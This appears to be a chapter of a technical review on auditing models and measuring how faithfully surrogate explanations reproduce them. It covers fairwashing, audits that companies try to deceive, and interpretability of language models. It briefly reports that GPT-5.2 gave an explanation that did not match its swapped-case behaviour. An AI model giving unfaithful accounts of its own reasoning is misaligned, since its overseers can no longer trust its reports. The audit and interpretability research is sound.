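The accuracy of a direct count depends on the decisions and cases it uses. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* considers a company that chooses which of its data to show the auditor. A supervisor with the full dataset can draw many random samples of the same size, measure each one's distance from the full data, and flag the company's sample if it is further away than 95% of them. The study finds that an unrepresentative sample can sometimes pass such tests while making an unfair model look acceptable. It is safest for the supervisor to calculate the ratio on the full data.

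The answers may also be false. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study companies that give auditors different answers from the ones they give users. They propose comparing the answers with labelled cases the auditor has collected independently. Too many mismatches suggest that the company has altered its answers.

They prove that this check fails if the company knows what the auditor will compare the answers with, so public reference data are unsuitable. They argue that FRAUD-Detect has the same weakness because its comparison relies on the output of the company's own model. The weakness matters less if customers supply the decisions they received, since the company can't change those afterwards.

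Even when audits used private labels, companies could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points in experiments with US employment records and photographs of celebrities. The researchers then set the alarm threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train and increased the audit to as many as 5,000 cases. The gap that a company could hide fell to zero for recognising smiles, but not for the other three combinations of task and model. Smiles are easy to recognise, so unaltered models make few mistakes and altered answers stand out. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, and nobody observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the method would probably work less well for the lender.

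Auditors can detect a misleading surrogate more easily if the company doesn't know which cases they will check. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The paper also shows that a few false answers can distort a direct count. In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, two false answers are enough to hide one percentage point of the gap between the groups.

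One protocol requires the company to record its answers for a large set of cases. The auditor then reads a smaller selection of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps the company from learning which records she reads. To be confident of passing, a dishonest company would have to falsify answers throughout the large set.

The auditor also includes some cases for which she already knows the real decision, perhaps from customers' letters. If the company has falsified $m$ of $n$ answers and can't recognise the $k$ known cases, the chance that she catches at least one false answer is about

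$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

If 40 of the answers about 1,000 loan applicants are false, an auditor who knows the real decisions for 50 applicants has an 87% chance of catching at least one false answer. The next table gives Godinot and colleagues' estimates for a company that hides half of its parity gap from an auditor with 50 known cases.

| Data and groups | Parity gap | Smaller group's share | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, secret selection |
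|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 16.4 points | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 14.8 points | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 2.8 points | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 points | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Secrecy makes detection between a third more likely and nearly twice as likely. The hate speech result is less alarming than it looks, because half of that gap is only 0.4 points. The researchers calculated these probabilities from formulas and the properties of each dataset, not from audits of real companies. The large set must also resemble the people the company serves, or passing the audit is weak evidence of how the company treats them.

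### Proving how an explanation was made

Cryptography can also tie an explanation to a particular model. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the company publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each decision, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the committed model produced the decision and that the stated algorithm produced the explanation. The customer and the company both contribute to the algorithm's random numbers, so neither can choose them alone. For neural networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

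*ExpProof* covers only local explanations. A similar proof for a global surrogate would stop a company from swapping models or departing from the agreed algorithm, but it would not make the surrogate faithful to each group. The lender could prove that the agreed algorithm produced its four rules even if those rules were unfaithful to some groups.

A proof also covers only the statement it proves. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines Confidential-PROFITT, a system that certifies the fairness of decision trees while keeping the tree and its training data secret. Its guarantee applies to a dataset the company chose and depends on the company having committed to that data honestly. If the data don't represent the company's customers, a regulator may learn little from a valid certificate about how the model treats them.

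It is harder still to prove that a company selected a favourable explanation from several genuine ones. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* tested this for counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would reverse a decision. It compared auditors who had the full stated procedure, part of it, or only the explanations, and concluded that detection is extremely limited in practice. Selected explanations are not always worse than others. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, explanations that avoided sensitive attributes changed fewer features on average than unrestricted ones. Ordinary variation between random runs was often larger than the effect of the selection.

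Checking too few explanations can also miss a problem. In one example, an auditor who had the company's code found nothing wrong in the first ten explanations, but 8 of the first 100 were worse than the stated procedure should have produced. Even if every explanation matched the procedure's output, that would prove only that the procedure could have produced them. In the 2019 fairwashing demonstration, an auditor who reran the code for the chosen rule list would have obtained the same list without learning about the other 599 lists.

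The paper therefore recommends limiting the company's choices in advance by setting standards for each sector and fixing random seeds before anyone sees the results. For the lender, a regulator could specify the surrogate algorithm, the maximum number of rules and the cases to use. An auditor who already has the cases and decisions can fit the surrogate herself.

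## Simplified stand-ins for language models

The lender's surrogate has a definite fidelity of 95% because it can be tested on a fixed list of 1,000 applicants, and each "approve" either matches the original model's decision or doesn't. Fidelity is harder to measure for a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, because it accepts any text as input and usually answers with more text. Nobody can list all the inputs it will receive. Its answers are also hard to compare, since two can mean the same thing without sharing any words, or have opposite meanings because one adds the word "not".

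Researchers avoid this problem by narrowing the question. They may study a language model that outputs only a label, compare only the next word that the model and its stand-in produce, or describe the model in plain sentences and test whether a reader can predict its answers from the description.

### Rules for a language model that acts as a judge

Companies use language models to judge text, for instance to flag harmful requests before a chatbot answers them. Such a judge outputs "harmful" or "harmless", so fidelity has its usual meaning. Finding conditions for the rules is difficult because text has no ready-made columns such as income. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used language models to propose the conditions.

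GloVE starts with individual texts. In one example, a judge wrongly labels as harmful a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. A language model suggests concepts that support each label. LIME picks out the words that influenced the judge, and a language model discards any concept that those words don't support. The result is a local rule that the question is harmful because of "cutting off heads", despite "culinary context". GloVE then groups similar concepts from many local rules and merges them under a broader label, but only if they imply that label with high enough probability.

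The researchers extracted rules for two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. They compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that fits a decision tree to individual words. Each table entry gives GloVE's fidelity first and GELPE's second.

| Data | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% / 61% | 93% / 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% / 71% | 73% / 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% / 34% | 97% / 99% |
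| OpenAIMod | 83% / 71% | 57% / 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% / 56% | 70% / 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% / 22% | 97% / 99% |
| XSTest | 74% / 52% | 60% / 63% |

The highest fidelity figures are the least informative because they come from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful requests. A competent judge flags nearly all of these, so a surrogate that always outputs "harmful" would match it almost every time. GloVE's fidelity was much lower on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. GELPE's small lead over GloVE in fidelity to LlamaGuard on XSTest is also misleading, because GELPE's F1 was 0.08, against 0.66 for GloVE. This suggests that GELPE found very few of the requests LlamaGuard flagged.

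Gajcin and her co-authors also pasted unrelated text around the original texts. On the OpenAIMod data, this lowered the accuracy of the judge, Granite Guardian, by 29 percentage points and raised that of GloVE's rules by four. They count this as robustness, but an auditor needs a surrogate that reproduces the judge's mistakes. Before the change, the rules were about as accurate as the judge. If that also held for the 100 texts in this test, the two must have disagreed on at least about a third of them afterwards, and fidelity fell from 83% to at most 68%.

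A rule about "violent language" is also harder to apply than one about an income of 50,000, because readers may disagree about which texts contain such language. In a small test on XSTest, 18 IBM employees each predicted the decisions of a judge, Granite Guardian, on ten prompts. Those given GloVE's rules got 60% right and those given GELPE's got 58%, while guessing would get 50%. Low fidelity may explain part of these low scores, since even applying GloVE's rules perfectly to the whole dataset would match the judge only 74% of the time. The researchers concluded that participants struggled to understand the rules.

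### Replacement models

Other researchers replace part of a language model with something more readable to see how the model arrives at its output. A language model's attention blocks move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and its multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic kept the attention blocks and replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a large collection of "features". Each feature is meant to represent one recognisable idea, such as an addition in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

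Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the real output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the output the features produce instead. $a_i^\ell$ is the strength of feature $i$, $W_i^\ell$ are its output weights, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function is zero for an inactive feature and levels off at 1 for a strong one, so the second sum roughly counts the active features. This is the same trade-off as in rule learning, except that the number of features active at once replaces the number of rules.

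The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had ten million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token. It reproduced the outputs of the model's MLPs with a normalised error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Nobody could read through all these features, and even a ten-token sentence would involve about 880 active features in the smaller model.

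When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Chance agreement would be far lower, because a model chooses among thousands of possible tokens. The researchers also left out easy cases by using only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still gives a figure of about 50% for full replacement.

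To study a single prompt, the researchers use a version that matches the original exactly. They record the original's attention patterns on that prompt, keep them fixed, and add the corrections needed to make every layer's output right. The lender could do the same by adding a list of the 50 exceptions to its four rules. Fidelity on the 1,000 applicants would be 100%, but the list would not explain why the black box rejected those 50 people.

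The researchers show how much the corrections contribute by drawing a graph in which arrows connect the words of the prompt, the active features and the output. Each correction appears as an "error node", which affects other nodes but is itself unexplained. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes. The stricter replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. In one example, the two scores were 0.80 and 0.61.

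Even this graph is usually too large to read, so the researchers prune it and count whatever they remove as error. The table shows the graph for one prompt at four levels of pruning.

| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a completeness of 0.95 and a replacement score of 0.8 on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores describe graphs of single prompts, so they don't measure how often a full replacement would produce the same output as the original model.

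Error nodes can dominate the graph on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not trace the refusal back to the request. Readers can see that gap, but fixing the attention patterns hides another one, because the graph shows which information moved but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break down attention as well.

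### The same output by another route

A replacement model can reproduce the original's outputs exactly and still compute them differently. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a tiny network whose workings they knew. It outputs "true" if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

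The transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it never used a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table, with one first-layer feature for each of the four combinations that make the answer true. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it increases less when an already active feature writes to later layers than when another feature activates there. A reader would wrongly conclude that the network computes the answer in one step rather than two.

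Whether this happens in real language models is harder to tell, because nobody knows their true workings. Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that handle each layer separately did not. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Ameisen and colleagues test for differences between the original model and its replacement by changing a feature's strength in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

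The ranking of replacements can also depend on the measure of fidelity. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active of a model's own neurons, the basic units of an MLP, and trained a small correction to the result. These pruned neurons reproduced the internal values less accurately than transcoders did, but changed the model's predictions less. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly on the original model's predictions. Still, it shows that a transcoder can improve its reconstruction score by capturing details that don't affect the output.

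They also retrained transcoders from a different random starting point and looked for features that appeared both times. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run. In one with a million features, only about 22,000 did, or roughly 2%. Many of the unmatched features may describe real patterns, but a reader would see a different set of them after each training run, much as with Bastani and colleagues' trees.

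### Written descriptions scored by prediction

A plain-language description can't make predictions itself, so a reader has to use it to make them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model as the reader. Given a set of judgements about which of two answers is better, a language model proposes principles that could explain them. The algorithm keeps one principle from each group of similar ones, tests how well each helps a model reproduce the judgements, and retains the best. The final list's score is the share of the original judgements that a language model reproduces by following it. This is ordinary fidelity, except that the model applying the principles is a second black box.

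*Report Cards* (2024) describes a whole model's strengths and weaknesses on a topic in a written "card." To score the cards, it rates several models with Elo, the chess rating system, once from their cards and once from their real answers, and calculates R² between the two sets of ratings. The cards did better than both general ratings from the website Chatbot Arena and a few sample answers. But a card could rank a model correctly without helping anyone predict its answer to a particular question.

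A prediction score also needs a baseline, because readers can often guess the answer without the description. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

In the loan example, always guessing "approve" is right for 55% of applicants and the rules are right for 95%, so the gain is 40/45, or 89%. For group B, always guessing "reject" is right for 65% and the rules are right for 75%, so the gain is only 10/35, or 29%.

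Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to language models' explanations of their own answers, which are local explanations. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar person, with and without the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of descriptions, the gain from seeing the explanation ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men.

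Such tests take less effort when language models act as the readers. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, reports that the most common automated test of written descriptions of a model's features is to have a language model make predictions from them. It warns that a high score may reflect the reader's skill rather than the description's quality.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts. The classifier had labelled half of these texts wrongly, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. The language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only the task and the label names, with no explanation or examples, apparently because they and the classifier had difficulty with the same texts.

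Explanations added little to this, and their quality hardly mattered. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth", while another used "professor" and "faculty" and treated them as evidence against the label. Both scored 71.2% on average. Hiding the label names didn't help, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing them. A useless explanation that linked "Class 0" to "surgeon" beat every real method. Poché and his co-authors recommend including an explanation like this as a control in every test, and testing more often on cases where the classifier is wrong.

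Predictors' baseline accuracy, measured without explanations, can also change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains language models to behave consistently with their explanations. This raised the baseline from 73.0% to 78.5% because the models became more predictable in general. The measured gain from explanations can therefore fall even as a model becomes easier to understand.

### Which inputs to average over

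Stand-ins for language models have many of the same problems as stand-ins for models of tabular data. They lose fidelity as they get smaller, equally faithful ones can provide different explanations, and average fidelity can be high even when a stand-in is wrong on a small group of prompts.

The comparison fails for inputs, because last year's applicants are a reasonable guide to next year's, but no one has agreed on a representative sample of inputs for a general-purpose language model. A company could report any fidelity from 57% to 97% for GloVE's rules for LlamaGuard by choosing how much weight to give each of the seven datasets. The fidelity of replacement models varies as widely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that one matched its original on 98.7% of tokens, compared with 50% in *Circuit Tracing*. The 98.7% figure came from a narrow set of memory tasks, though the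 two papers also used different models and transcoders. Even at that rate, a 100-token answer would match from start to finish only about 27% of the time if mismatches were independent.

Mayne and colleagues faced a similar choice when picking the cases to predict. Changing one detail at a time can miss how details combine, while inserting random words produces text that nobody would write. If the new question is too different from the original, the predictor needs facts that the explanation doesn't include. They chose real records that differed from the original in at most two features. This method works for records of patients or employees, but not for a request to write a poem.

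High fidelity on familiar text may not extend to new kinds of text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the matching opening bracket. The researchers simplified the attention block that does this by reducing its internal representation from 32 dimensions to as few as four, keeping the directions in which 1,000 training strings varied most.

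The simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often predicted something different. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

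A different simplification, which made the model attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, had the opposite fault. It was faithful on the new patterns but did slightly better than the original on the deeper strings, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the original's abilities.

Friedman and his co-authors then trained models to predict the next character in Java programs and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head (a component of an attention block) at a time and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement with the original model was lower in the new languages. The gap was small for spaces and common keywords but large for words already used in the program, such as variable names. For those words, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language.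 More deeply nested Java code caused no visible gap, so the researchers could not have predicted from the bracket experiment which new inputs would lower agreement.

The researchers used small models and simplified one component at a time, and they expect that simplifying many components together might cause larger differences. Fitting the simplification to examples of the new kind might help in some cases. But a feature that matters only for rare inputs may vary little in the data, so a method that keeps the largest variations will drop it first.

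## How fidelity should be measured and reported

A reader given only the loan surrogate's rules and the figure "95% fidelity" cannot tell that the surrogate wrongly approves a quarter of group B. About a dozen more lines would let her see this, and the lender could compute nearly all of them from the data it already has on the 1,000 applicants.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* offers a short checklist for reporting explanations of trained models. It covers the data, the type of surrogate and its settings, measures of faithfulness and robustness, variation between random seeds, computing limits and known failures. Most of these items suit local explanations, and the checklist leaves out the baseline, results by group and parity gap that a report on a global surrogate also needs.

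### The test data and the output

A fidelity report should begin by describing the test cases, because a surrogate usually matches the cases it was fitted to better than new ones. In their 2021 study, Aïvodji and colleagues used two thirds of each dataset to train the black box, a sixth to fit the surrogate and a sixth to test it, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Keeping the black box's training cases out of the test also helps, since a model that has memorised some of them may treat them differently from new ones. A designer who tries several sizes of surrogate and keeps the most faithful needs another set of cases for the final figure, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck.

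The report should also state who chose the test cases, because a company that picks its own can pick easy ones. It should also state how old the cases are and which version of the black box was used to decide them.

The next choice is whether to compare decisions or scores. Many black boxes calculate a score and approve everyone above a cut-off, so a surrogate can match the decisions without matching the scores.

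| Applicant | Black box's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the two models agree on all four decisions, but R² for the scores is only 1 − 0.18/0.34 = 0.47. The surrogate's scores don't show that applicants 2 and 3 were borderline. If the lender raised the cut-off to 0.7, its model would reject applicant 2 while the surrogate still approved her, and agreement would drop to 75%. A report should therefore give both the agreement rate and R² when the black box produces scores. *Context-Adaptive Inference* also lists rank correlation, which would suit a lender that funds the highest-scoring applicants until its money runs out.

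R² has its own weakness. It measures errors relative to how much the black box's outputs vary, so the same error lowers the score more where they vary less. An average squared error of 1 gives an R² of 0.9 where the variance is 10, but 0.5 where the variance is 2. *Faithful to What?* found that fidelity for Californian house prices dropped at the lowest incomes. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network's behaviour being more curved there, but its price estimates may also vary less, which could explain some of the drop. Reporting the typical error in dollars beside R² would help readers separate the two explanations.

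### Baselines and chance

A fidelity figure means little without a baseline, which is the fidelity of a surrogate that always predicts the black box's most common output. This baseline equals the share of test cases in which the black box gives that output. In the loan example, the output is "approve" and the baseline is 55%. If a model approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that always predicts "approve" has 95% fidelity.

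R² already contains a baseline, since always predicting the average scores zero. In one of Eshbaugh's tests, a network learned the curve $y = x \sin x$ almost perfectly, and the best linear surrogate for it scored −0.01. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line is nearly flat.

For yes-or-no outputs, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two models would reach if they approved people at their actual rates but independently of each other:

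$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The lender's black box approves 55% of applicants and the surrogate approves 60%. Independent decisions at those rates would agree on 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 51% of applicants. The observed agreement is 95%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.90. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa is most useful when one output is rare. Suppose a fraud detector flags 20 payments in 1,000. One surrogate also flags 20, including 10 of the same payments, and another flags none. Both agree with the detector on 98% of payments, but kappa is 0.49 for the first and zero for the second.

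However, the loan surrogate beats the baseline by 40 percentage points and has a kappa of 0.90, even though it hides the whole parity gap. Kappa drops to 0.53 when calculated for group B alone.

### Results for each output and each group

Reporting fidelity separately for each black-box output shows whether the surrogate's mistakes run in one direction. The loan surrogate reproduces all 550 approvals but only 400 of the 450 rejections, or 88.9%, so its rules make the lender look more generous than it is. The first fraud surrogate reproduces only half of the detector's flags, even though its overall fidelity is 98%.

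Group fidelity needs an interval, because groups can be small. For the 150 matches among the 200 people in group B, the usual formula gives

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.75 \pm 0.06,$$

or roughly 69% to 81%. If the lender had data on only 20 members of group B, the same 75% would have an interval from about 53% to 89% by Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples.

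The usual formula fails for group A because, with no disagreements, it gives an interval of zero width. A simple replacement is to use about $3/n$ as the upper limit on the true rate of disagreement when $n$ cases contain none. With 800 cases, fidelity is then at least about 99.6%.

These intervals account only for chance in which applicants were in the test set. They apply to one fixed surrogate, and refitting it to a different sample might produce different rules with a different fidelity in group B. Repeating the whole procedure, as Aïvodji and colleagues did with ten splits, shows the variation from refitting.

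Group fidelity doesn't determine the parity gap, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The report should therefore show the black box's gap next to the surrogate's, which here are 25 points and 0. Both gaps are measured on the same 1,000 people, so the difference between them, 25 points with an interval of 19 to 31, is more certain than either gap alone.

### Coverage and size

Coverage is the share of cases that the stated rules decide, which is 70% for the loan surrogate. The default rule gives the other 300 applicants the same answer, so its 90% fidelity on them is no better than the baseline. Kappa is always zero under a default rule, and the surrogate therefore doesn't show how the lender distinguishes among these applicants.

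If the rules have no fixed order, the report should also count the cases that fit two rules with different outputs. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such a check, in which Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether any case had more than one explanation and whether every case had at least one.

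Reports should give a surrogate's size along with its fidelity, because size shows how much the reader has to read to benefit from that fidelity. Giving the fidelity of a slightly longer surrogate would also help. If adding a fifth rule to a four-rule surrogate would raise fidelity to 98%, a reader may prefer the longer version.

### Other populations and other surrogates

A surrogate's fidelity on this year's applicants may not last. The best check is to run the black box on cases from another place or year and measure agreement again. In experiments by Lakkaraju and colleagues, fidelity was up to 18 percentage points lower on such cases. If no such cases exist, the designer can at least reweight the ones she has. If group B grew from 20% to 40% of applicants and nothing else changed, the loan surrogate's fidelity would be 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 75% = 90%. Reweighting cannot be used to predict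 fidelity when the applicants themselves change, for example when two features stop being correlated.

Reports should give the black box's own accuracy alongside the surrogate's fidelity. In Eshbaugh's housing test, the network became much less accurate at high incomes while fidelity stayed about the same.

A report should also show how much an equally faithful surrogate could differ from the one presented. Aïvodji and colleagues define the equally faithful set as all surrogates of the chosen type whose loss is at most $(1 + \tau)$ times that of a reference surrogate. If the loss is the number of disagreements and the reference surrogate disagrees with the lender's model on 50 people, a $\tau$ of 0.1 would admit any four-rule list that disagrees on up to 55. The designer then searches this set for the surrogates with the smallest and largest parity gaps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through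 the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes solvers that can systematically explore such sets for small rule lists and trees.

The search should record features as well as gaps. If age works as well as years with one employer in the third rule, the report should print both versions. A reader who sees only one will assume it fits the data best.

The report also has to name any features the fitting algorithm was not allowed to use. Otherwise readers may take a feature's absence from the rules as evidence that the black box ignores it, as many of the law students in the bail experiment apparently did. If the researchers had disclosed that they excluded race and gender, the students could have known that the absence was not evidence about the black box, though nobody has tested whether this would have changed their answers.

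Finally, the designer should show readers some of the disagreements, chosen at random so that she can't pick harmless ones. Five examples would have been enough in the lender's case, because if disagreements affected both groups equally, the chance that all five came from group B would be about 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,000. *Context-Adaptive Inference* also recommends reporting where local and global explanations conflict. A local explanation for one of these five people might include her postcode, which appears in none of the lender's rules.

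### The loan surrogate's report

Suppose that the lender's designer left group membership and postcode out of the surrogate. The full report would then look like this.

| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| Test data | 1,000 applicants held out by the lender |
| Output compared | Decisions, not scores |
| Overall fidelity | 95% (94% to 96%) |
| Baseline, always "approve" | 55% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 |
| Fidelity for approvals and rejections | 100% and 88.9% |
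| Fidelity for group A | 100% (at least 99.6%) |
| Fidelity for group B | 75% (69% to 81%) |
| Coverage | 70% |
| Fidelity under stated rules and default | 97.1% and 90.0% |
| Size | Four rules, five conditions |
| Fidelity if group B were 40% of applicants | 90% |
| Parity gap, black box and surrogate | 25 points and 0 points |
| Parity gaps possible at 95% fidelity, with no limit on length | 0 to 50 points |
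| Features left out | Group membership, postcode |
| Disagreements | 50 people in group B, rejected by the black box and approved by the surrogate |

The two parity gaps are the clearest warning, because they show directly that the surrogate hides the difference between the groups. The fidelity for group B and the list of disagreements would also have alerted a careful reader. The lower fidelity for rejections and the range of possible gaps are weaker signs, since many harmless surrogates would have similar results. Overall fidelity, the baseline, kappa and size would have reassured her.

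If she doesn't know which groups matter, or the lender never recorded them, she won't see the strongest warnings. She would still see that all 50 mistakes are wrong approvals, and she could look for something else those people have in common, such as where they live.

### Problems that the report does not catch

The report is weakest when features are correlated. For the lender whose rule about the river stands in for group membership, nearly every line would look perfect, with fidelity of 100% overall and in both groups and a kappa of 1. The parity gap would be 100 points for both the model and the surrogate, so the reader would know that the lender treats the groups very differently, but she would still think the address was the reason.

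Two lines of the report come close to helping. The list of omitted features might show that the designer never let the algorithm use group membership. If she allowed it and refitted the surrogate, she might find that a rule about the group works exactly as well as the rule about the river. The report would then contain both rules, but agreement on real applicants cannot show which is true, and finding out requires a test that changes one feature at a time.

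The report also can't show a fault that affects nobody in the test data. If the company gives testers different answers than it gives customers, every line of the report may correctly describe a model that customers don't use.

### How high fidelity needs to be

The fidelity a surrogate needs depends on what the reader wants to learn from it.

| What the reader wants to know | What has to hold | Does the loan surrogate qualify? |
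|---|---|---|
| How the model treats most applicants | Fidelity well above the baseline | Yes |
| Whether the rules fit one person's rejection | A match for that person | For 400 of 450 rejected applicants |
| The parity gap to within five points | Overall fidelity of 99%, or the two gaps themselves | Only with the gaps |
| Whether a fault hits 0.5% of applicants | A direct search for the fault | No |
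| Which features the model uses | Tests that change the features | No |

The 99% in the third row follows from the limit on hidden gaps when the smaller group is 20% of applicants. If that group were 5% of applicants, overall fidelity would have to be 99.75%. Reporting the two gaps is also much easier than proving such high fidelity, which takes many test cases. To be 95% confident that a surrogate disagrees with its model on less than 1% of cases, a tester needs about 300 cases with no disagreements. For less than 0.25%, the tester needs about 1,200.

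Even a mediocre surrogate may be good enough for someone looking for possible faults, because she will check each one against the black box. Bastani and colleagues found the problem in their diabetes model this way.

Existing results show that a single minimum fidelity for all surrogates would work badly. A regulator that required 95% would have accepted the surrogates that hid more than half of the parity gap in the Portuguese bank's marketing data, since their fidelity was above 96%. It would have rejected every surrogate that Setzu and colleagues reported for the COMPAS data in their main comparison, including a tree with more than 1,000 rules. Some black boxes are harder to imitate than others. A company that knew the threshold could also pick whichever passing surrogate made it look best. In the loan example, a 95% threshold is just low enough to allow a surrogate that hides everything.

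Requiring 100% fidelity would usually make the surrogate for a complicated model too long to read, and it would hold software to a stricter standard than people. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgements and concluded that such explanations are largely unreliable. This comparison matters to a lender who would otherwise rely on a loan officer, though it doesn't excuse a misleading surrogate.

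A better rule would set requirements for a particular use. For a fairness review, a regulator could require the surrogate's parity gap to be within two points of the model's and its fidelity in every large group to exceed some minimum. The loan surrogate would fail the first requirement by 23 points.

### How researchers report fidelity

Most researchers report plain agreement between the surrogate and the black box. Aïvodji and colleagues trace this measure to Craven and Shavlik's work on TREPAN in the 1990s and say it is still the popular choice for global explanations, despite several criticisms. Phillips and colleagues describe studies that treat the black box's outputs as the correct answers and apply an ordinary measure of accuracy.

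Some studies go further, though each adds different lines.

| Study | What it reports besides overall fidelity |
|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues (2019) | Coverage, overlap between rules, size |
| Setzu and colleagues (2021) | Number of rules, comparison with larger trees |
| Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) | Unfairness of both models, results on new people, range of unfairness |
| Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) | Fidelity by group, error in the parity gap |
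| *Faithful to What?* (2025) | Accuracy of both models, a linear baseline, results on other incomes |
| Gajcin and colleagues (2025) | F1, results on altered texts |

Together, these studies cover most of the loan surrogate's report, but none covers all of it. The omissions can matter, as the bail study's missing coverage figures do.

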